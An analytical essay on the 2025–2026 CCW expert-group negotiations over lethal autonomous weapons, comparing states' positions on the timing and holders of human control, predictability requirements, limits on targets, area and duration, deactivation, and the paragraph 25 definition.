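The United Kingdom warned that focusing on one point in a weapon's life cycle would miss much of the governance that supports lawful conduct, such as rules about who may use the weapon and how. But its delegate also tied human judgement to the proportionality assessment in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. A test engineer cannot make that assessment, because the military advantage of destroying a particular tank depends on the battle at that time and place. The British position therefore seems to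 require a human decision at the planning stage or later, but not necessarily a way to recall the munition.

France takes a similar position but asks for somewhat more. In 2025 it called the early phases essential because that is when people programme the system and define its mission limits, and it said that compliance would depend on the quality of that framework. The operator must also be able to monitor the system's reliability during deployment. Some situations would call for more direct control, such as deactivation where feasible. France lets the commander decide when this applies, so its reading is flexible enough to cover many weapons but difficult for outsiders to apply.

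### When an early judgement goes stale

Under the most permissive readings, a commander who sets the target parameters before launch has already exercised control. Türkiye came closest to saying this outright. According to the United Nations transcript, on 4 September it recorded its understanding that the elements do not rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has authorised in advance.

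Ireland's delegation worried that, under such readings, the gap between human judgement and the use of force grows the longer a weapon operates by itself, until a determination made before activation stands in for human judgement indefinitely. Austria could not accept wording that suggested a one-off authorisation was enough because, it said, people should reassess the situation "in loops" as it changes. Norway based the objection on Article 57, which also requires constant care to spare civilians. Norway understands this to mean that people must reassess an attack as circumstances change.

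Supporters of early control answered with legal and practical arguments. The United States said that automated measures had for decades put into effect human judgements about what the law requires. A munition that destroys itself at the edge of its search area, for example, is carrying out its commander's decision, even though the commander is no longer watching. The US delegation also said that existing law does not require a specific determination of legal compliance, and that making one is not always practical. Türkiye argued that if an enemy jams the link, a weapon that must wait for permission may be unable to defend itself or complete its mission.

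China said that armed forces have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that the operators of these weapons cannot know beforehand when they will engage. China was arguing about which weapons count as LAWS, but its example also bears on timing, because it shows that a delay between the human decision and the explosion is not new. Mines are an awkward precedent, though, since states adopted special rules on them in the CCW partly because they keep working long after the reason for laying them has gone. The United States drew on those rules when it proposed neutralising or deactivating an autonomous weapon that no longer serves its military purpose.

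The American delegation then moved somewhat closer to Ireland's position. According to the United Nations transcript, it said it appreciated the concern about long delays and suggested that forces also take steps, "to the extent feasible", to call off, pause or redirect an engagement, or to watch the weapon and step in. This would extend the American reading well beyond a single decision at launch, at least for weapons with a reliable communications link.

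What the measure would require, and of whom, depends on the word "feasible". The crew of a munition without a radio link can't feasibly recall it, so the measure would require nothing of them after launch. If feasibility also applied to the designers, they would have to justify leaving out the link. The United States said that intervention is sometimes not feasible, but did not say whether designers must make it possible when they can. India treated the ability to deactivate a weapon as a design feature and wanted the text to take account of each weapon's characteristics. China proposed that developers incorporate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", which rightly places the duty on developers but lets them decide whether it applies.

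When a weapon flies for half an hour over a road the commander has just surveyed, the commander's judgement has little time to become outdated. But for a munition that can wait for days, the Irish objection seems stronger than any of the replies. Most of the dispute is therefore about weapons that operate for long periods or in places where civilians come and go. Limits on area and duration can reduce how much changes after launch, but they don't give the commander any information about what has changed.

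Russia avoids the question of when people must exercise control. It accepts that they must, but leaves the form to each state. In September 2026 it also objected to making the anticipated effects of an attack a criterion, asking who would decide afterwards whether someone had forecast them correctly. The question is fair, since a reasonable forecast can still prove wrong. But Additional Protocol I, to which Russia is a party, already requires commanders to weigh the harm they expect. Ukraine's delegate cited the "reasonable military commander" standard of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia as an example of existing law that judges decisions by their anticipated effects. Russia instead proposed saying that people exercise control directly or indirectly "in accordance with applicable IHL", which keeps the legal duty but does not specify when anyone must act on it.

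### When a late decision is a formality

Human Rights Watch argued in 2025 that people should exercise control at the time of attack, not long before, because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change quickly. Sri Lanka took the strictest position among the states that spoke in September 2026. It wanted continuous oversight and called "indirect" control a legal loophole that would reduce human control to programming before the mission. But its delegate acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts to find a compromise.

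A late decision can give a human as little control as an early one. An operator who has four seconds to veto a target may do little more than confirm what the software has chosen. At the 2025 consultation, the Interagency Institute, an observer, warned that control can be meaningful only while operations move slowly enough for human cognition. Singapore's air-defence example illustrates the same problem.

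Human Rights Watch answered this kind of argument by saying that the level of human control should determine whether a setting is suitable for a weapon, rather than the setting determining how much control is enough. On this view, a weapon should not be deployed where events move too fast for a person to judge. That is persuasive for a crowded town but much harder to accept for a warship under missile attack, whose crew might have no other defence. Ireland, a firm supporter of human control, told the 2025 consultation that systems in places with few civilians, such as the open sea, might need less direct control.

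This is why Ireland's proposal of September 2026 asked for a lasting capacity to act but did not require anyone to approve each shot. Ireland maintained that existing practice already meets this standard. Under the proposal, the commander in the loitering munition case could still call off the search after hearing of a refugee column, but would not have to confirm every tank.

Finland objected that the wording could mean an operator must be able to intervene at any point, which is impossible after the point of no return. Germany suggested keeping the capacity to intervene but deleting the words "throughout the operation of the system". This would resolve Finland's objection, but a state could then argue that the capacity may end at launch, and the proposal would do little to guard against outdated judgements. An exception for only the last moments before impact would have met Finland's objection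 while keeping more of that protection. Norway's position is close to this, since it interprets the wording as requiring the means to act only when the law requires a new judgement.

South Africa's statements show how difficult it is to maintain a strict position. In March 2025 it said that identifying, selecting and engaging targets must always remain under human control, and that the requirement for a person to be in the loop at all times should be explicit. By September 2026 it still wanted both human judgement and human control in the text, but it asked for flexible rules on changes during a mission because battlefield conditions change.

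### Operator, commander or chain of command

The soldier who launches the munition may be following a plan that a headquarters drew up. If control means being able to stop the weapon, the soldier probably has it, but if it means deciding that the attack is lawful, it lies mainly with the officer who approved the plan.

In May 2025, South Africa associated control with operating the weapon and engaging a target, and judgement with the higher-level decision to authorise the weapon's use. It wanted the text to spell out both responsibilities. Australia also assigned judgement to commanders and others in the chain of command. It used "control" for the measures that determine a weapon's effects, including some that engineers take during development.

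The drafts were less consistent about which human they meant. Until late 2025, the description of LAWS referred to intervention by a human "user". The United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), a transcript from March of that year, records that the ICRC defended this word because it covers commanders and others who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, as well as operators. But the December draft, as Acheson noted, replaced "user" with "operator", which more readily suggests the person at the console.

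By September 2026 the description referred to "personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack". A weapon falls outside the description if these people chose the specific target themselves. The phrase resembles Article 57, which places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it avoids a choice between operator and commander. However, it establishes only whose choice of target counts, not which of these people must be able to stop a weapon that chooses its own.

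Some states prefer to place control in the chain of command as a whole. The United States holds that forces apply the rules on attacks through a responsible chain of human command and control. It has pointed out that the people who can limit a weapon's effects may not be the people responsible for using it. Spain's delegate disliked the expression "chain of command and control", because armed forces have only one chain, and control is among its responsibilities.

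Sharing control this way reflects how large organisations fight, but it may leave no one with enough control. The engineer never saw the road, the reviewer approved a type of weapon, the planner relied on both, and the soldier followed the plan. Sri Lanka's delegate argued that liability for war crimes depends on a person's intent and knowledge. If control had become a technical exercise, the delegate said, it would therefore be very hard to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure. Panama also linked human control to the need to identify who is legally responsible.

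Defenders of the chain of command can reply that artillery crews already fire at coordinates while someone else chooses and assesses the target. That division works because an identifiable person makes the assessment. The Chair's draft called for a responsible chain of command and for a human to assess the legal obligations, but several states wanted to loosen the requirement for human assessment. Israel and Russia wanted to keep the chain of command and delete the assessment. China considered "responsible" subjective and legal obligations an internal matter for each state, so it also proposed cutting the detail.

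The United States took a middle position. It did not want an assessment of legal obligations as such, but it listed three measures that are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, steps to limit civilian harm, and an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, including expected civilian casualties. Time pressure could affect how thorough the assessment was, but the assessment could not be skipped. This gives the chain of command a definite task, though the United States did not specify which member must carry it out.

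Belgium found another gap in the rule on changing a weapon's mission during its operation. The draft required a human to carry out or authorise any substantial change, but it did not specify which human. An employee of the manufacturer could have approved new parameters generated by the weapon without knowing anything about the battle. Belgium suggested the wording "a human operating the system", which would exclude such an employee. Read strictly, it would also exclude a commander who had reserved the decision for herself.

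## What the human must understand and be able to limit

A commander with the authority to stop an attack must also know when to use it. Before launching a loitering munition, the commander needs a fair idea of how its software will treat a tractor, a bus or a burnt-out tank, and a way to limit the effects of a mistake. States argued over both requirements until the last days of the September 2026 session. Most of the specific wording on knowledge was removed, but several limits on the weapon's operation seem to have remained.

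### Four properties of a weapon that learns

Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, mainly through testing, guidance and training. By June 2026 the Chair had added that LAWS should be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which are requirements on the weapon itself that training alone cannot meet.

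Some delegations asked what the terms meant. According to Hankyoreh 21, a University of Nottingham representative answered on 3 September that specialists in AI and robotics already use them, and offered definitions for LAWS. A weapon is predictable if people can reliably anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. It is traceable if they can record, preserve and reconstruct its inputs, outputs and behaviour. It is explainable if they can understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. In ordinary engineering usage, a system is reliable if it performs its function consistently under stated conditions. A system can be predictable without being reliable, such as a sensor that fails in every rainstorm.

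Machine learning makes all four harder to establish. The software learns from many examples how to recognise a target, and even its engineers may not know what rule it uses. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of a weapon trained to attack military trucks covered in snow, which might also attack a civilian truck under a white cloth. That software could pass every test in which the only white trucks were military ones.

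For such a weapon, predictability largely means knowing its error rates. Trials might show that it mistakes one civilian lorry in 500 for an armoured vehicle. The commander then knows roughly how often to expect a mistake but not which lorry the weapon will misidentify, and the figure holds only where conditions resemble those in the trials. Most learned software stays fixed after training, so the trial results at least apply to the version in use. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, they gradually stop applying to it.

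A weapon with high average accuracy can also fail every time in one particular condition. It may classify 99 per cent of vehicles correctly but still get every vehicle under a white cloth wrong. A commander who knows only the average would consider it reliable.

Traceability is technically the least demanding of the four, because it depends on keeping records and not on understanding how the software reached its result. For the loitering munition, the record would include the sensor images, the software version, the target profile and the match that triggered the dive. The munition destroys itself on impact, so it would have to transmit the record first, which jamming could prevent. A good record can't undo a wrongful strike, but it can help engineers find the fault before the next one. (It could also serve as evidence for inspectors.)

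Explainability is the most difficult property to achieve with deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most image recognition. Engineers can estimate which parts of an image influenced a result, but that analysis doesn't help an operator who has four seconds to veto a strike. The commander would benefit more from knowing beforehand that the weapon confuses covered lorries with armoured vehicles. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls this practical knowledge "functional understanding" and describes it as a key component of meaningful human control. The campaign wanted to keep the draft's measures on understandable interfaces, instructions and training, which would help users acquire this understanding.

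### The argument over the terms

On 2 September Russia, India and Israel objected that the meaning of terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" was unclear. The objection had merit, since even the Nottingham definition of explainability doesn't specify who must understand the weapon, or how deeply. A developer looking for a fault and a commander planning an attack need different explanations. But delegations had working definitions available the next day, and could have refined these instead of dropping the terms.

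Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements. According to Hankyoreh 21, its delegation argued that people who understand how a system reaches its results can better identify bias, assess its effects and correct it. The truck under the white cloth is an example of this bias because the fault comes from how the training images were selected, and an engineer can correct it only after noticing it.

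Türkiye's delegation objected on 3 September that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that it agreed absolute predictability was unattainable and was not asking for it, but that a weapon still had to be predictable. The two delegations disagreed less than the exchange suggests, because the drafts called only for "sufficient" or "adequate" predictability, and neither word implies perfection. But neither word specifies how many errors are too many, and a single figure would hardly work, because an error rate that is tolerable on the open sea could be disastrous near a town.

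Mexico welcomed the new terms and linked them to testing. According to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript of the afternoon session on 2 September, its delegate wanted trials to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, partly because the algorithms might be biased. Mexico preferred the phrase "realistic simulations" but could also accept the ICRC's idea that tests should be representative. A test can be realistic without being representative, for instance if it reproduces one snowy road in great detail but never includes a civilian truck. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the March session, went further and asked for testing and the other life-cycle measures to become legal requirements.

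On the morning of 3 September, the Chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the four terms as agreed terms of humanitarian law, but he kept them because they mattered to many others. He also added an explanation of what each required. None of the four appears in the final report. Moon Ah-young, who heads the South Korean peace group Peace Momo and followed the session in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that removing them weakens the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

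The remaining requirement is looser. When the Chair presented the report a week later, he said only that a weapon's use and expected effects must be such that they "can be understood", according to the UN transcript. The December draft had asked states to ensure that these effects "are understood". On 3 September, the Chair had explained that the wording changed because understanding is difficult to ensure. That is true even with training, but under the new wording a state could comply by producing a good test report, even if the commander never read it.

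### The deleted rule on foreseeable effects

The December draft also prohibited the use of LAWS when people could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The prohibition applied to particular uses, not whole types of weapon, so the same munition might be lawful to use over an empty desert road but unlawful at a border crossing where refugees were arriving.

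On 2 September Israel asked the Group to keep "limited" and delete "anticipated". According to Hankyoreh 21, the Israeli delegation said that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information they have beforehand. In Israel's view, attackers do not have to foresee a weapon's effects to use it lawfully, and unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States objected on different grounds, saying that the rule duplicated a separate provision under which states may use LAWS only in accordance with international law.

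Austria said it found the objections hard to understand, because the rule had long been in the text without challenge and fully reflected existing obligations. Spain and Panama complained more generally about requests to delete so many provisions after three years of discussion.

Israel's reading has some support in the wording of Additional Protocol I. Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires, and the article does not mention anticipating those effects. But Article 57 requires attackers to weigh the civilian harm they may expect, which they cannot do without some idea of what the weapon will hit. Setting limits also takes foresight, because a commander who confines a munition to ten kilometres of road must have a reasonable idea of who will be using that road.

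The draft also called for anticipation only "as required by IHL". If the law requires only a reasonable forecast, as Israel maintained, the rule did too. Israel may have feared that others would read it more strictly, but delegations had already suggested ways to prevent this in the neighbouring paragraph on human control. Canada proposed "effects that can be reasonably anticipated", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September. The United Arab Emirates wanted people to take anticipated effects "into account" without making them the sole basis for a decision, and Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated".

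The American objection is harder to answer on legal grounds, since Austria agreed that the rule reflected existing law. If both were right, deleting the rule changed no one's obligations. But it made the text less useful to an officer, who learns little from being told to obey the law and more from being told to check whether the weapon's effects can be foreseen and contained. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the session, called the rule essential for a similar reason. In the ICRC's view, the rule and the four technical properties together put the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The final report contains neither the rule nor the four properties.

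On 1 September, the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University jointly proposed instead that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the circumstances at the time, taking account of the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. This would have placed the duty on identifiable people and made it harder for a state to rely on an engineer's understanding when the commander had none.

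### Limits on targets, area, time and number

Limits help most where the human's knowledge is incomplete. Suppose again that the munition's software mistakes one civilian lorry in 500 for an armoured vehicle, and treat each lorry as a separate chance of error. If 50 lorries use the road during the half-hour search and no real target appears, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰, or about 10 per cent. A ten-hour search in the same traffic would encounter 1,000 lorries and raise the chance to about 86 per cent, even though the software's error rate is unchanged.

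A limit on area also reduces the number of encounters, and it affects what the weapon encounters. The commander can survey ten kilometres of road before the launch and exclude the stretch beside a market. Nobody could survey a thousand square kilometres as carefully. But a small area isn't necessarily safe, since a 200-metre search box may contain only the market.

Limiting the types of target reduces how many civilian objects the weapon could mistake for a target. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar, whereas many resemble a military lorry. A narrow target profile therefore often protects civilians more than a shorter flight does, although the commander can't learn from it whether anyone is standing beside the radar.

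The number of engagements determines how often a weapon can repeat an error. A single loitering munition can make only one wrongful strike, but a launcher with twenty missiles could make twenty before anyone noticed. All twenty might have the same cause, because the software would misidentify a column of lorries under white cloths each time. The calculation above is too simple in this respect, since real errors tend to come in groups. Norway wanted a limit on the number of attacks before "some kind of reauthorization", so that a person could look at the first results.

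Before the last week of talks, the Chair had replaced the limit on the number of engagements with a general reference to the "scale of the operation". Norway accepted that scale covers the number of engagements but wanted the more concrete wording, and the ICRC said the two were not duplicates. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Under the general term, a commander could still limit the number of engagements, but could instead restrict only the area of the operation and let the weapon fire every time it finds a match.

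China objected to more of the list. Its delegate called the references to scale, duration and area "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only the types of target, arguing that armed forces can meet the requirements of distinction and precaution in different ways in different battles. The argument is partly reasonable, since a long search over an empty sea may endanger no one, but the draft set no maximum for any of these limits, so a state could have allowed long searches at sea and short ones near towns.

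The United States opposed new law, but it wanted a stricter text on this point. The draft required that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, and the US delegate considered this too weak because the law requires people to actually limit them where necessary. He also wanted to add "adjust", since the right precaution is sometimes to attack at another time or place. The ICRC defended the list partly because "can" means that a user must have the means to impose a limit but need not impose it on every occasion. Compared with the ICRC's reading, the American wording would require more of the commander in a particular attack but less of the weapon. It might allow a weapon with no adjustable limits if the attack required none.

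Bangladesh feared that words such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make safeguards optional, while Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances.

### Military objectives by nature

Under humanitarian law, an object can be a military objective for several reasons. A tank or a warship is one by its nature. A school becomes one through its use if soldiers set up a headquarters there, and a bridge may become one because of its location. A ferry that an army is about to requisition can qualify by its purpose, meaning its intended future use. In each case, destroying the object must also offer a definite military advantage.

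The ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, so a weapon that matches its shape against a target profile cannot detect the change. This problem doesn't arise with a tank, which is military by nature. The ICRC claimed only that such a restriction would bring a "significantly lower risk" of striking a protected object. Some risk would remain, because the software may still mistake a tractor for a tank, and a correctly identified tank may be parked next to a hospital.

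The ICRC cited earlier drafts as precedents, but their wording was not always so exact. The December 2025 version would have limited LAWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", which is not the legal term and could include a bus full of soldiers. The July 2026 draft omitted this restriction, and the ICRC asked the Group to add a new one limiting LAWS to military objectives by nature, together with a ban on weapons that target people.

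The counter-argument is that the law already allows attacks on objects that have become military through their use, and that armed forces need to make such attacks. Israel's general view that existing law is enough is consistent with this argument. Many irregular forces have few tanks and fight from pickup trucks with machine guns or rocket launchers mounted on the back. It is doubtful at best that the ICRC's rule would permit an autonomous weapon that searched for such trucks, even in a desert without civilian traffic.

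The ICRC did not dispute that its proposal would add restrictions to existing humanitarian law, and wrote in its paper that a future treaty should do so where necessary. The disagreement is therefore about how much military usefulness states should give up for a simpler and safer rule. For a munition that can recognise only shapes and heat patterns, the ICRC has the better case, because the lawfulness of an attack on the pickup depends on facts the munition cannot detect. The case would be weaker if the search were brief and the commander could see the ground, because the pickup would have little time to change its role.

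### Changing the mission and switching the weapon off

All these limits are effective only if the weapon cannot lift them itself. Otherwise, a munition that finds no tanks might extend its search to lorries, or follow a convoy off the road into a town. The drafts therefore required human involvement in any major change to the mission, and the December version specified that this included changes made through real-time machine learning.

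Israel proposed prohibiting only changes that would violate humanitarian law. Its delegate argued that a system can lawfully update itself, with no one involved at the time, within legal and technical constraints that people have set in advance. This approach makes sense for a drone that flies around a storm, but as a general test it has a serious drawback, because people would discover whether a change was lawful only after the software had made it. China feared that the draft would lead to constant human control and exclude changes that people had reliably authorised beforehand. The United States saw practical and legal problems with the draft, while the United Arab Emirates supported it as a way of keeping people in charge of important changes.

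Distinguishing between changing a plan and choosing among authorised options might have addressed some of these concerns. If the commander has approved two stretches of road, a munition that moves from one to the other stays within its parameters. Türkiye interpreted the rule this way just before the report was adopted, according to the United Nations transcript. On 3 September the Chair replaced "substantially" in the rule with "material", which he considered less ambiguous, though an engineer could not determine from either word which changes need approval.

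The same problem arises between missions. A software update can change how a weapon recognises its targets, and earlier tests are then little guide to how the new version will behave. The drafts called for a review of such modifications, but the final report omits this provision too. States already required to review new weapons may still have to review major changes to existing ones.

Recalling a munition and setting it to self-destruct protect against different dangers. A commander who can recall a munition can call it off if a bus pulls in beside the target. A timer that destroys the munition after thirty minutes can't do this, but it does prevent the weapon from searching indefinitely or lying armed in a field. The December draft accepted either method, so even that relatively strict version would have allowed a munition that no one could recall.

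The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" because humanitarian law sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. It therefore preferred the test of military purpose from the CCW's rules on mines. China pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. This makes a lost connection relatively safe for civilians, but gives the enemy a reason to jam the connection.

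Ukraine's delegate said that the measures had parallels in the Hague Conventions of 1907. One of those conventions prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. States thus agreed on an exact time limit for one simple weapon, long before they had to deal with weapons as varied as a missile-defence gun and a munition that waits for days.

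### What the final report kept

The deletions listed in Hankyoreh 21's comparison of the June draft with the final report do not include the limits on target types, duration and area, or the measure on deactivation, which suggests that these remain in some form. The Chair had also said on 3 September that the text on measures was essentially in line with the Group's 2023 report, according to the UN transcript. States may have found it easier to keep language that resembled what they had already accepted.

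| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the weapon | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood" | Use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not named; added by June 2026 | Absent |
| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition absent |
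| Types of target, duration and area | Listed as ways to limit effects | Apparently kept |
| Number of engagements | Listed as a way to limit effects | Absent |
| Changes to the mission | None of significance without human intervention | Dropped, apparently in the last hours |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | Apparently kept |
| Restriction to military objects | Included, with a defined perimeter | Absent from the July 2026 draft and apparently not restored |

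A state can therefore cite agreed language when it asks another state how long its weapons search, over what area and for which targets, but it has much less to cite when it asks how often the software is wrong or whether the weapon can widen its own search.

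## Which weapons are covered, and whether a lack of human control makes them unlawful

The limits on area, duration and types of target apply only to weapons that count as LAWS. A government can endorse all these limits and still exempt a weapon by defining LAWS in a way that excludes it. It can also accept that the weapon is covered but deny that a lack of human control makes it unlawful.

British military doctrine once defined autonomous weapons very narrowly. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A loitering munition that searches a road for armoured vehicles would not have counted, because it matches shapes without understanding its commander's intent. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*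 (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that the definition seems to have served a political aim. The ministry softened it in 2022. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, counts any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes missile-defence systems that armed forces have used for decades.

### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

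The Group's September 2026 report describes LAWS in paragraph 25. Delegations argued over almost every part of the description.

| Phrase in paragraph 25 | Main alternatives in the talks | Effect of the adopted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| "operating together" | "functionally integrated" | Parts of a loose network can form one weapon system |
| "capable of" | "designed to", or a test of primary function | The designers' intentions don't matter |
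| "results in loss of life" | "with lethal force", or no such condition | The weapon must be able to kill, but need not do so each time |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | Setting a target profile beforehand does not count as intervention |

The Chair introduced the wording about parts that "operate together" on 31 August. The United Kingdom had complained that "functionally integrated" had no understood definition, while Mexico valued that phrase because it showed that the parts need not be physically joined. The Chair said the new wording meant the same thing in simpler language.

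Aurel Sari disputes this in EJIL: Talk!, arguing that functional integration limited the system to components the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may help a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Components can operate together much more loosely than that. In a modern network, a drone's camera might spot a vehicle, software on a distant server might classify it, and whichever launcher is nearest might fire. The next engagement could involve a different camera and launcher, so no one could list the parts of the weapon system in advance.

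New Zealand's reading would limit the problem. Its delegate said the deciding factor was whether the parts operate together to enable identification, selection and engagement. The description would then not cover the weather station, which does none of these things, but would still cover the camera and the server. Sari points out that states might then have to carry out an Article 36 legal review of equipment that isn't a weapon, and doubts whether the Group intended this.

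The dispute over "capable of" was mainly with China. Its delegate gave the example of a system that marks targets or lights up a battlefield and that might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. To exclude such equipment, China proposed limiting the description to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". India had also suggested "designed to". The Chair replied with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but proved highly effective against tanks. According to the United Nations transcript, he stated for the record on the last day that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. He added that the Group had considered but not adopted tests based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

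China had a point that paragraph 25 is too broad. Lundgren and Wood also consider it far too broad, because a system built only to destroy equipment can kill people when debris falls on an inhabited area. But a design test has a worse flaw, because the state that builds a weapon also decides how to describe its purpose. The manufacturer of an anti-tank munition could say that its primary function is to destroy vehicles, even though the crews usually die with them.

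### Lethality and the choice of target

The word "lethal" was in the Group's mandate, but humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and civilian objects from damage. Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon would fall outside the description if a civilian lost a limb but survived. South Korea and Australia supported adding "with lethal force", while Austria, Cuba, Ireland and Nigeria were among those that objected or had serious doubts. Russia preferred "lethal consequences". The Chair told delegations that he needed the reference to lethal force to get consensus.

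He also argued against describing a result, because no one knows until after an attack whether it has killed anybody. The adopted phrase, "results in loss of life", does describe a result. It avoids his objection only because "capable of" comes before it, so the weapon needs only the capacity to kill. Subparagraph (b) adds that a weapon still counts if a particular use causes no deaths. Panama's civilian is therefore covered if the weapon could have killed.

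The meaning of the last phrase depends on what counts as human intervention. At the online consultation of May 2025, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and the United States wanted the description to include the ability to identify a target as well as to select and engage it. The United States argued that this would exclude simple contact mines, which explode when touched, without identifying a target. Austria objected that only one of the five loitering munitions in the Chair's background paper would then qualify, according to Varella (2025), *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*. The ICRC feared that states would treat setting a target profile as identification. Since people nearly always set the profile, most of the weapons that worried the ICRC would then have fallen outside the description.

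The Group kept "identifying" but dealt with the ICRC's concern in subparagraph (a). A weapon is still covered if a person has designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It is excluded if the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". On the last day, the Chair explained that a specific group is one the personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system selects does not qualify.

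Under this rule, a commander who sends a munition to look for armoured vehicles along a road is using LAWS, but one who has seen six tanks in an orchard and launches six munitions at them is not using LAWS, even if software decides which munition hits which tank. Bangladesh wanted to change the wording to "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target. The Chair declined because the word "group" would then have added nothing.

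Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand and Pakistan saw a loophole in the exclusion, because the tanks may have left the orchard by the time the munitions attack. The Chair first proposed excluding a weapon only if personnel also determined "the moment of engagement", which would have brought more weapons under the description. Singapore answered that no one can specify the exact moment even for an ordinary missile or torpedo, because the target moves. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, which Ireland thought promising. The understandings the Chair recorded on the last day define a group, but not how long before the attack personnel may choose one.

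A weapon outside paragraph 25 is still subject to humanitarian law, as France's delegate stressed, and paragraph 25 does not prohibit the weapons it covers. Czechia nevertheless wanted to avoid wording that automatically included air defences and the systems that protect vehicles against incoming rockets. Many of these seem to qualify, since they pick their own targets and can kill. Subparagraph (c) allows states to change the description later.

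### Software that advises a person

Australia's delegate said the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that provide information to LAWS, according to the United Nations transcript. But paragraph 25 does not explicitly exempt these systems, so whether it covers them depends on what happens to their output.

The same software can fall inside or outside the description depending on how it is used. If an officer chooses a target from the software's list and orders the attack, the software and weapon together fall outside the description because a person has determined the specific target. If the list goes straight to a munition that attacks the first entry, both are probably inside it because they are operating together without human intervention.

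It is difficult to classify a system when an officer approves every target it suggests within seconds. Formally, the officer determines the target, and neither paragraph 25 nor the Chair's explanation sets a minimum amount of thought. A state could therefore take a system out of the category by adding an approval button. Czechia suggests that states look at the functions people actually perform in a particular operation, as well as the system's technical architecture. This is a better test because it would distinguish an officer who rejects doubtful targets from one who never has time to. But it would also make the classification depend on how a unit works on a given day.

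Leaving advisory software out of the description has a practical justification, because armed forces use software throughout the planning of an attack and a text covering all of it would hardly be about weapons. But because of this exclusion, the requirement of human judgement in the 2026 elements does not apply to some of the systems where that judgement may be weakest.

### China's five conditions

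China would draw a second line, within the category of LAWS, between "unacceptable" weapons and the rest. Gerald Mako sets out the test, from a Chinese working paper of 2022, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). A weapon is unacceptable, and should be banned, only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is lethal
- it is fully autonomous, so that no one can intervene
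- no one can terminate its operation
- its effects are indiscriminate
- it evolves in ways that people do not control

The ban covers only weapons that meet all the conditions, so a weapon that fails one of them is not banned. The loitering munition is lethal, and without a radio link no one can intervene once it has taken off. But if it has a timer that destroys it after thirty minutes, a state can argue that its operation does terminate. If its software stays fixed after training, it doesn't evolve. If it can tell a tank from a bus most of the time, its effects are arguably not indiscriminate. A timer and fixed software are both easy to build in.

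Even an old-fashioned anti-personnel mine would pass, because it does not learn. Yet it is lethal, it needs no operator to set it off, the person who laid it may have no way to disarm it, and it can't distinguish a soldier from a child.

The fourth condition narrows the ban further in legal terms. If "indiscriminate" has its usual meaning, any weapon that meets this condition is already unlawful, and the other four conditions only limit which of those unlawful weapons the new ban would cover. China could still argue that an explicit ban would draw attention to an especially dangerous class of weapons before anyone fields them, and that states are more likely to agree on an extreme case. China also proposes regulating all other LAWS, which would need "appropriate" human involvement. In Mako's reading, this requirement fits supervising a weapon better than approving each target, and it leaves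 room for many of the systems that China is developing.

These five conditions had not changed by the end of the 2025 sessions. China has also said it will support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", which in its view means that states must first agree on characterisation and scope. The design test it proposed in August 2026 would have gone further than the five conditions, because a weapon that failed the test would have been exempt from regulation as well as prohibition.

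### Two tiers with different contents

China's scheme is one version of the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. Many treaty supporters also want two tiers but would prohibit many more weapons. Mako cites a 2023 working paper in which 14 states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, proposed a protocol to ban LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law and impose strict human oversight on the rest. According to him, Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) also takes a two-tier approach, and the weapons it would prohibit include those without context-appropriate human control. The 39 parties behind that statement included France, Germany and Pakistan.

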